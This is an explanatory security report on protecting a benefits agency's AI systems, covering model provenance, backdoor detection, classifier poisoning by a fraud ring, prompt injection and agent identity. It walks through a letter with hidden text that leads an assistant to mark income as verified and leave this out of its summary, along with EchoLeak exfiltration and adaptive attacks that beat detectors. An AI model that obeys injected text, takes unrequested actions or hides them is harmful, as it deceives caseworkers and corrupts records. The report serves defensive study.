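Australia requires developers to verify the source and integrity of models and training data (ISM-2086 and ISM-2087), but the Australian Signals Directorate gives little guidance on how to do this. Its introduction to these controls discusses models leaking sensitive data, even though it appears under the heading "Artificial intelligence model poisoning".

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing one number in a model file gives a different hash. The supplier publishes the hash, and the agency recalculates it after downloading the file to check that it matches the published one. A hash on the same web page as the file offers little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the hash. ISM-2027 therefore calls for a digital signature, or a hash sent over a secure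 channel, before any software file enters the developers' official store. The definition of such files is broad enough to include models.

Hashes also stop split-view poisoning if the curators record one for every item and users discard anything that doesn't match. They do not stop frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the snapshot when the curators calculate the hash. A general web crawl has no reviewed original to compare with, so the six agencies suggest trusting an item only when many separate sites agree on it. They advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot check properly.

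A benefits agency that buys a language model has little choice, since the supplier has already used such data. The guidance recommends asking the supplier to certify that the model is free from known compromised data, but an honest supplier could still certify a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

#### What a valid signature proves

To sign a model, the supplier calculates the file's hash and combines it with a private key that only the supplier should hold. The agency checks the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, somebody with the private key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since.

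A model's signature does not verify anything that happened before signing. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poison came in with the web text and every later stage was clean, so a developer in that position would sign the backdoored model in good faith.

| What happened | Would the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker altered the file on a download site | Yes |
| An attacker substituted a model signed with a different key | Yes, if the agency checks whose key it is |
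| An attacker stole the supplier's key | Only after the supplier revokes the key, and if the agency checks for revocation |
| An attacker supplied an old, genuine version with a known flaw | No, unless the agency also checks the version |
| The supplier trained on poisoned data | No |
| An employee planted a backdoor before signing | No |

Signatures can protect the agency's own records too. The six agencies recommend signing the original dataset and having each person sign the changes they make. An insider who rewrote 300 fraud verdicts would then either be identified by their signature or leave records that fail the signature check. An investigator who took a bribe could still validly sign a false verdict, but the agency would know whose cases to review.

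#### File formats that can run code

A model file needs to contain only numbers and a description of how they fit together, but some older formats allow more. Python's pickle format, which the machine-learning library PyTorch long used by default, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a model file, and the command will run as soon as an engineer loads the file.

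ISM-2072, the Australian rule on non-executable formats, addresses the risk of hidden commands in model files. A format such as safetensors holds only the model's weights and a header that describes them, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it. Converting an older file to this kind of format removes any hidden commands, but engineers should do it on an isolated machine because the conversion may involve loading the original, which could run them.

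Conversion also copies the weights, including any backdoor in them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from poisoning, which trains bad behaviour into the model without adding such code.

#### Provenance records and bills of materials

Provenance records show where data and models came from and who has changed them. The 2025 guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but cannot secretly alter old ones.

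A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials would add the base model and its version, the training and fine-tuning datasets, and a hash of each. It is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a public model, an agency that keeps these records for its systems can search them for every system built on that model.

The list can only include what the supplier knows. A supplier can name the web crawl it used without knowing that it contains 250 poisoned pages. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns that records of how developers built a piece of software do not by themselves show that it is trustworthy. NIST lists provenance (SR-04) and component authenticity (SR-11) among the controls it may add to its predictive-AI overlay, but has not yet drafted guidance on applying them.

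#### Data validation

The six agencies recommend removing duplicates, filtering out statistical anomalies and checking facts against other sources before each training run. They also suggest training several different models and taking a majority vote of their outputs, since poisoned data may affect only some of them.

Filters catch careless poisoning, such as thousands of nearly identical examples. They are less reliable against text that looks normal, and a small failure rate can be enough for an attack to succeed. A filter that removed 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents would leave 250, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' test. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for the large models that others build on, and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

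#### Separate environments and control over changes

Australia requires organisations to keep development, testing and production environments separate (ISM-0400) and to modify software only in development (ISM-1419). At the benefits agency, an engineer would train a new classifier in development, and a tester would measure it in a separate environment. A third person would approve the hash of the tested file, and production would load only a file with that hash. The pipeline's account would have only the permissions needed for training, so it could not replace the approved model.

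The six agencies also advise checking the training database's certificate before each run and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

These controls work less well for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, because the agency has no file to hash. The agency can use the contract to ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, then repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

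### How well backdoor detection works

None of these checks shows whether the weights contain a backdoor, so researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining the finished model. The largest public effort was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing.

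The programme left large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because they accept too many possible inputs to search. Attackers can also use subtle triggers, such as an abstract concept. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models. They also found that models develop weaknesses nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell an attacked model from a flawed one. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model also remains unsolved.

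In 2026, Microsoft reported some success with a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. The scanner prompts a model to repeat text it has memorised, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples that poisoned them. It then picks out suspicious phrases and scores them, partly by whether they make the model's output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reported a low rate of false alarms. But the scanner needs the model's files, and it works best when the backdoor's trigger always produces the same response.

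A broader trigger can defeat the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples of text from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, and only one had anything to do with the series. The paper tested the idea behind the scanner, not the whole scanner.

Results for other detectors depend heavily on how they are tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters, and its method flagged every backdoor in its own experiments. It also flagged two of six clean models until the researchers adjusted the scores for differences in training. It then flagged none of the six, but a detector with a 30% false-alarm rate would do the same 12% of the time. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) started with only three backdoored models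 and five clean ones, and its scanner classed clean models as suspicious. During development, a harmless tutorial about encoding text also set off an alarm.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, on six models with backdoors that changed how they classified text. BEAT failed because its assumptions did not fit these backdoors. A benefits agency should therefore ask which types of backdoor a scanner has found in independent tests. A positive result is a good reason to investigate a model, but a negative result is little evidence that the model is free of backdoors the scanner was not built to detect.

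Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. A planted command to download a script is harmless if the assistant cannot run commands. Controls on actions do not help with the fraud classifier, whose only action is to give a score.

### How applicants influence the fraud model

The six agencies say that organisations should protect new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data. At the benefits agency, which retrains its classifier on closed cases, much of that new data comes from the people the classifier assesses.

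Suppose the training data includes 200 applications from people who say that small cleaning firms pay them in cash, and investigators found fraud in 80 of them, or 40%. A real classifier combines many fields, but the one in this example gives each such application a risk equal to the share found fraudulent. The agency refers any application with a risk above 30%.

A fraud ring helps n people who really do this work, and are entitled to benefits, to apply. The classifier refers them all, and investigators correctly clear them. The share falls below the threshold when

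80 ÷ (200 + n) < 0.30,

which means n must be at least 67. With 70 such applications, the share is 29.6%, and the retrained classifier stops referring this group. The ring then submits 100 false claims. Nobody investigates them, the agency records them as genuine, and at the next retraining the share falls to 80 out of 370, or 21.6%. From this point, every successful fraud makes the next one safer.

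Most of the controls above would miss this. The files have valid hashes, the investigators signed their own verdicts, and the first 70 applications are true, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong. A ring that spread its 70 applications over two years would also escape the test the six agencies suggest, which treats abrupt changes as signs of an attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift in the data.

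The agency can break the loop by using the results of its random 2% check on low-scoring applications instead of treating uninvestigated cases as genuine. On average, investigators would check two of the 100 false claims and find fraud in both. Each checked case represents 50, so the agency would count 100 frauds among the new claims in the training data. The share would rise to 180 out of 370, or 49%, and the classifier would refer the group again. With so few checks the estimate is rough, and investigators still have the 13% chance of checking none of the 100.

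Engineers can also keep a set of confirmed frauds that new applications cannot change, and test every new version of the classifier on it before release. In this example, the retrained classifier would miss all the cash-paid cleaners in that set. The test would not show whether a ring had caused the change, because the 70 honest applications are also real evidence that many of these workers deserve a lower score. An investigator would have to look at recent cases from the group before the agency released the new version.

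## Prompt injection: when the input carries instructions

Prompt injection takes effect when the assistant reads the attacker's text, which a claimant can supply by uploading a letter. It doesn't require changing the model, whereas a fraud ring that poisons the benefits agency's classifier has to wait for the next retraining.

### Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because both let data act as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He worries that engineers who know how to fix SQL injection will expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

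Suppose the agency's website looks up claimants by surname. Badly written software pastes whatever someone types into the middle of a database command, so a person who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can change what the command does. A parameterised query removes this flaw. The software first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database interprets it. The software supplies the surname afterwards, so the database can only compare it with other surnames, whatever it contains. The Australian Signals Directorate requires software to use parameterised queries or a similar method, stored procedures, for all database interactions (ISM-1276).

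A language model processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. It predicts each next token from everything before it, whether that came from the agency, the caseworker or the claimant. Developers put markers between the parts of the input, but the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model likely to treat the text after them differently.

The letter also has to influence the output, or the summary would be useless. A surname in a parameterised query influences the result only through the comparison the programmer wrote, whereas a letter can affect any part of the model's output, including the words that call a tool.

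David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, to be solved "if attainable", and the 2026 paper points out that researchers still need a precise definition of that separation. Under one popular definition, a model should ignore every instruction in text tagged as data. That would rule out some ordinary work, such as a caseworker asking the assistant to follow the steps in a guidance document.

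### One letter under a caseworker's login

Suppose the agency has improved its access control since a sentence in a claimant's letter first led the assistant to mark her income as verified, and now passes the caseworker's identity to every service. The same attack could still work:

1. The letter tells the assistant, in small pale type, to mark the income as verified and to leave this out of its answer.
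2. A caseworker asks for a summary, and the search software fetches the letter because he may read the case.
3. The model's output includes a call to the tool that marks income as verified.
4. The records system confirms that this caseworker may verify income in this case, and changes the record.
5. The model writes an accurate summary of everything else.

The caseworker sees a normal answer, and the log records that he verified the income. Passing on his identity did not help, because he has the right to do this. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix one by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably tell which part of their input a request came from.

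The agency can clean or mark the letter before the model reads it, use a model trained to resist injected instructions, screen the letter or the output for signs of an attack, or redesign the assistant so that the letter cannot trigger a tool call.

### Defences that work on the text

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the first three of these. It tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks designed around each defence. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through. Software generated some of the adaptive attacks by proposing a text, measuring how well it worked and improving it. More than 500 people in an online competition produced others.

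Several of the tests used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The table covers the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers distinguish trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
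| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector model must repeat a secret while reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | A second run with a different request shows whether the text itself causes tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

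These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the defences faced different tests. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, saw the detector's confidence score after every try. A claimant who uploads a letter gets neither the score nor a quick answer. An agency should read the results as what a determined and well-informed attacker can achieve.

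#### Delimiters and sanitising

The software can put delimiters around the letter and tell the model that everything between them is material to summarise. An attacker may imitate the closing delimiter, so the software has to remove any copies from the letter or use a delimiter that nobody can guess. Sanitising removes material that has no legitimate purpose, such as text in the same colour as the page.

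Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching stop crude attacks, letting through as few as 1% of those in AgentDojo's fixed set. The adaptive attacks succeeded without breaking the markers. One common technique was to present the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does nothing to counter this, because the malicious action appears to be part of fulfilling that request.

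Removing invisible text would stop the attack in the example letter, but the claimant could write the same sentence in ordinary black type. A caseworker who opened the letter might notice it, but the agency bought the assistant so that caseworkers would not have to read every page.

#### Trained instruction hierarchy

Developers can also train a model to prioritise the agency's instructions over the user's, and both over anything in a document. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists this "instruction hierarchy" among the newer measures that organisations have begun to use for agents.

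MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, compared with 96% for the adaptive attack. Most of the attacks that beat trained models imitated the style of system instructions. A model that has learned to prioritise official-looking text is vulnerable to this kind of imitation.

Nasr and colleagues see researchers repeating a mistake made earlier with image classifiers, which was to train a model on a fixed collection of attacks. This protects the model mainly against that collection. Adversarial training did better because it searched for new attacks while the model was learning. Doing this with language is much harder, because there are practically unlimited ways to phrase an instruction and automated searches still miss attacks that people find.

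#### Detection filters

A detection filter is usually a smaller model that labels text as safe or suspicious. ISM-1924, the Australian control on screening prompts, applies to what users type. In the example, the caseworker typed only a request for a summary, so a filter limited to typed text would have correctly labelled it safe. The agency also has to screen the attachment.

Attachments are hard to screen because letters to a benefits agency are full of requests. Claimants ask staff to record a new rent, correct a date or treat a case as urgent. A request to mark a payslip as checked may come from an honest person who doesn't know how the agency works. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful attacks were not obviously harmful, and that detectors could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms on honest text.

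David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. When Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors, adaptive attacks still got through.

#### Output filters

Output filters check what the model produces. Australia requires one that blocks sensitive data and improper content (ISM-2094). It would probably not help with the letter, because the summary contains nothing improper and the damage comes from the tool call. The agency could extend the filter to tool calls, but caseworkers mark income as verified every day, so the filter would probably struggle to tell the malicious call from a legitimate one.

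Output controls are more useful against data theft, though they can fail there too. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could add the email to the model's input together with internal documents. Copilot could then put internal information into a web address that the employee's software requested without the employee clicking anything, which sent the information to the outsider.

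EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's injection detector and its measures for removing outside links. Permission-aware retrieval would not have stopped it, because the employee was entitled to read the email and the documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some researchers design the software so that malicious text cannot influence which tools run, instead of trying to recognise such text. In the dual-model pattern, proposed by the developer Simon Willison, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model with no tools. CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, adds a record of where each piece of data came from.

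Suppose the caseworker asks the assistant to read a payslip and enter the claimant's monthly income. A system like CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the list of tools, but not the payslip. It writes a short program: open the payslip, get the monthly income from it, enter that figure in the record.
2. The quarantined model reads the payslip and returns a figure.
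3. The software that runs the program labels the figure as coming from the claimant.
4. Before each tool runs, the software checks a written policy on whether data with that label may go into that tool.

If the payslip also contains an instruction to mark the income as verified, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the payslip cannot add one. This design is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, because the software fixes the plan before the data arrives.

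The protection restricts actions but does not ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate. An instruction in the payslip could still make that model report the wrong income or omit an inconsistency from a summary. A caseworker who trusted the summary might then mark an incorrect income as verified himself.

#### What the separation costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models and trying each task three times. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with both. Many tasks require passing data from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, which the policy forbids.

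The checks did stop the remaining attacks. Five of 622 completed attack runs (0.8%) succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. CaMeL lost almost half its usefulness to prevent these few attacks, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts that nobody designed to beat CaMeL. The two-model split already defeats most of them, because in about two-thirds of the task and attack pairings, the task's program never calls the tool the attack needs. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the other third, where the policy matters.

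Sixteen tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval around the 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%. Other evidence is consistent with this result, however. Garby and colleagues cite a test of a different system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions.

#### Letting some untrusted data through

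Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that lets the planning model mark particular uses of untrusted data as acceptable. The model must do this when it writes the program, before it reads any outside data. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. Without these exceptions, completion fell by about ten percentage points or slightly more in the two models they tested. Randori is a rival to CaMeL and its designers made the comparison themselves, so someone else needs to repeat it.

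Both successful attacks exploited the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. A record of where the data came from cannot show whether such a payment is genuine, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from the attacks they claim to stop.

For the benefits agency, this exception covers much of the daily work. A payslip is supposed to determine the income in the record, and a tenancy agreement the rent. A strict policy would prevent the assistant from entering either figure, while a lenient one would let it enter whatever figure the document contained. The lenient policy would leave the agency no worse off than before it had an assistant, if somebody still checks the document. The agency could let the assistant enter a figure as "declared"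 and require a caseworker to compare it with the payslip before changing it to "verified".

Tracking where data comes from is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak secrets when a program skipped a step. Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a claimant's savings are below a limit. CaMeL labels the marker as secret only if the change happens, but an unchanged "yes" also reveals that the savings are at or above the limit. Randori's software comes with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak, as long as developers label the data sources correctly.

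### How often injections succeed in tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (CAISI, 2025) shows how much an agent's measured resistance depends on the attack used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, used AgentDojo to test agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks. The best new attack succeeded on 81% of the office tasks held back for testing, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings.

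The model dates from 2024, and developers have since trained models to resist injection better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition that tested later models. People sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents, and more than 60,000 attacks (about 3%) made an agent break its rules. For most of the forbidden behaviours, an attacker needed only 10 to 100 queries to get nearly any of the agents to comply.

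*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder task. In each of its 41 scenarios, the attacker had to cause a particular harmful action, and in nearly all of them also had to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, similar to the claimant's letter, an email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of a summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed the attack.

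The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 of which succeeded, against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the developers sponsored the competition and have staff among the paper's co-authors, but the organisers hid the models' names from the participants.

The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, advantages that a claimant would lack. However, the rates include every failed experiment, so they understate how often a finished attack works.

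In the competition's results, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so general test scores are a poor guide for an agency choosing a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks on more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker who has found an attack on a robust model may therefore already have one that works on an agency's cheaper, less robust model.

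The organisers tested newer models in further rounds until August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection.

Success rates are much higher still when models process business documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on industrial tasks such as customs classification, procurement and quality inspection, using documents that contained injections. The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Those that aimed to falsify the result succeeded most often, with rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. A forged entry in a benefits record would have the same aim.

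These rates differ so much because the tests measured different things on different models and defences. An agency cannot take any of them as the chance that a letter will fool its own assistant. To estimate that chance, it would have to test the assistant with its own tools and documents, using testers who know how the defences work.

### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

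1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

At the benefits agency, k is the number of times the assistant reads a hostile text, not the number of claimants. If five members of staff ask for a summary of the same case, a single hostile letter has five chances to succeed, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

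Real attempts are rarely fully independent. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. With p = 57%, the formula would give almost 100%. But the average combined tasks with very different success rates. If three tasks succeeded 95% of the time and two never did, the average would also be 57%, and repetition could not raise it above 60%. An agency should therefore apply the formula to each harmful action separately.

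In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate against each model stayed roughly constant over time. Attackers can learn from their failures, but there was little sign overall that this made later attempts more likely to succeed.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect the attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that stops the attacker for good, the attacker has only about a 9% chance (1 ÷ 11) of succeeding before the alarm, even with unlimited attempts. This assumes that somebody investigates the alarm and that a blocked claimant cannot return under another name. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

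### Whether filters are worth having

Official advice is to use filters but not to rely on them. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that validating, sanitising and delimiting retrieved content "cannot be relied upon" to make it trustworthy or eliminate indirect injection. The accompanying control, ISM-2158, still requires all three, and other controls in the same manual require filters for prompts and outputs. David C says marking data can make injection harder, but advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, and still call detectors "useful—but limited".

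Both positions are right because they concern different attackers. Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten injections, reducing the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 0.5%. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one works falls from 40% to 5%, which is worth having. Over 1,000 attempts, it stays above 99%. The filter protects the agency from people who copy an attack from the internet and try it once or twice, and it may alert the agency to other attackers. A persistent attacker will also look for wording that the filter misses.

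The Australian Signals Directorate requires retrieved content to be treated as untrusted even after filtering. Content that passes a filter, such as a letter, must still have no influence over system instructions, access rules, tool permissions or the need for human approval. An assessor can therefore accept a filter as evidence that attacks will succeed less often, but not as a reason to let the assistant do more.

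How much an assistant can be allowed to do depends on what the agency could tolerate if an injection worked. In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude changing a benefits record. David C accepts that the remaining risk is too great for some systems, which may be a poor use for language models. For other systems, he passes on the rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a claimant's letter could not verify her income, because she cannot verify it herself.

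## Identity and permissions for AI agents

A model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading, but this rule is hard to enforce if every request reaches the records system under the same name. Each request to the benefits agency's records system has to include the identity of the agent making it, the name of the caseworker the agent is working for and the task she gave it. These details are often missing because most agencies built their access systems for people and for programs that do the same thing every time.

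### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder that also held the billing records, so it had permission to write there. A user with no right to change the billing records asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

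In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from four other countries described a modern version in their joint guidance on agents. In their invented example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent goes live. Other agents start to rely on its decisions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool used by the agent can then change contracts and approve payments through it. In the logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays detection.

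Sending the user's identity with each request would stop an employee from getting this agent to approve a payment that he could not approve himself. It would not protect the benefits agency from the claimant's letter, because the request would carry the identity of the caseworker, who has the right to verify income. The claimant does not have that right, but nothing in the request would identify her.

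### A separate identity for each agent

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says that people commonly let an agent log in as them, and that this removes accountability because the receiving system cannot tell the agent from its user. The joint guidance asks developers to give each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. At the benefits agency, the assistant and the service that builds the search index would have different keys, and neither would hold a caseworker's password.

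The agency then needs a register of its agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) requires each entry to record the agent's identifier, owner, business purpose and permissions, the accounts and credentials it uses, and the tools and data it can access (ISM-2135). The joint guidance adds that organisations should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any unregistered agent or key. Otherwise, an engineer who forgot about a trial agent would leave behind a working key that nobody is monitoring.

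Agents prove their identities to each other and to other services through mutual TLS. Under ordinary TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, only the website presents a certificate, but mutual TLS requires one from both sides. A service can therefore verify that a caller holds the agent's private key.

Credentials should also expire quickly. An API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, works for anyone who has it until somebody revokes it, and NIST warns that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. A key that leaked in March would still work in June if nobody had noticed the leak, but a credential that expired after five minutes would be of little use to a thief. Australia now prefers short-lived credentials for applications (ISM-2141) and forbids sharing them between applications or between testing and production (ISM-2143). For high-impact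 actions, the joint guidance recommends issuing credentials only when needed and requiring fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation would reveal that an attacker had replaced the assistant's software, but it would not detect prompt injection. An assistant that follows instructions in a claimant's letter is still running the code and model that the agency approved, with a valid certificate and a correct entry in the register.

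### How a token carries delegation

A certificate identifies the assistant but not the caseworker it is working for. OAuth is the usual standard for connecting the two. It lets one program use another service on a person's behalf without that person's password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token for that service. A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds a token that describes who logged in.

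An ordinary access token can identify the caseworker and the web page she is using, but it does not show that an agent behind the page is acting for her. An extension of OAuth called token exchange, which became an internet standard in 2020, can add this information. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, one from the caseworker's login (the subject) and one that proves its own identity (the actor). The server checks both tokens and, if the agent is allowed to act for the caseworker, issues a new token for the task.

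The standard allows the new token to be used for either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the token names only the caseworker, and the records service treats the request as hers. In delegation, it names her as the subject and the assistant as the actor. An agency that wants to know later whether the caseworker or the assistant made a change has to choose delegation. According to Attribit ID's *Security leaders*, a newer OAuth draft adds a field that lets an application request a particular agent as the actor.

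If a caseworker asked the assistant to enter the income from a payslip, the delegation token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The agency's authorisation server | Shows whose signature to check |
| Subject | Caseworker 417 | The person the agent is acting for |
| Actor | Benefits assistant | The agent making the request |
| Audience | Records service | No other service should accept the token |
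| Actions | Read payslip; enter declared income | What the task needs |
| Case | 20931 | The only record the token covers |
| Issued and expires | 10:02 and 10:07 | Limits the use of a stolen token |
| Key | Fingerprint of the assistant's public key | Ties the token to its holder |
| Token number | 88213 | Links log entries to this task |

The authorisation server signs the token to prevent changes, and the key field protects against the use of stolen tokens. Under the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol, the assistant must also sign each request with its private key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on preventing attackers from obtaining tokens.

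Traditional OAuth permissions are short labels such as "write records". A token with only that label would let the assistant change every record the caseworker can change. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows the finer permissions in the table, such as one action on one case. The agency still has to write software that requests and enforces them.

#### Workload identity

The assistant needs a way to obtain the credential that proves it is the one acting. An engineer could paste a permanent key into its configuration, but that would bring back the problem of stolen keys. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, avoids that problem. Its companion program, SPIRE, checks which program is requesting a credential and which machine it is running on, and issues a short-lived certificate or token if they match its records.

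If one copy of the assistant serves 600 caseworkers, all their sessions run under the same SPIFFE identity. The records service therefore cannot use that identity alone to limit what the assistant does for a particular caseworker. It also needs the subject, case and actions from the token.

#### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling tools and data sources. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as MCP's primary method of authorising agents. The protocol's June 2025 specification requires a tool server using OAuth to accept only tokens issued for it and not to pass them on to other services. Without these rules, a misbehaving calendar tool that received the caseworker's token could use it to open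 her case files.

The same specification makes authorisation optional, so the agency has to check that each tool server requires a token. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues that MCP permissions are often under-specified, and that asking a person to approve a new OAuth connection for every interaction creates unnecessary work. SpruceID sells an alternative based on digital credentials. Australia addresses part of the problem through ISM-2137, under which only an administrator may approve an outside OAuth application, so a caseworker could not connect the assistant to a tool she found online.

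### Why permissions should intersect

A valid token establishes who is making a request and on whose behalf. The records service also needs a rule that uses those facts to decide whether to allow the request. Let U be the set of actions the caseworker may take, A the set the agency allows the assistant to take for anyone, and T the set the current task needs.

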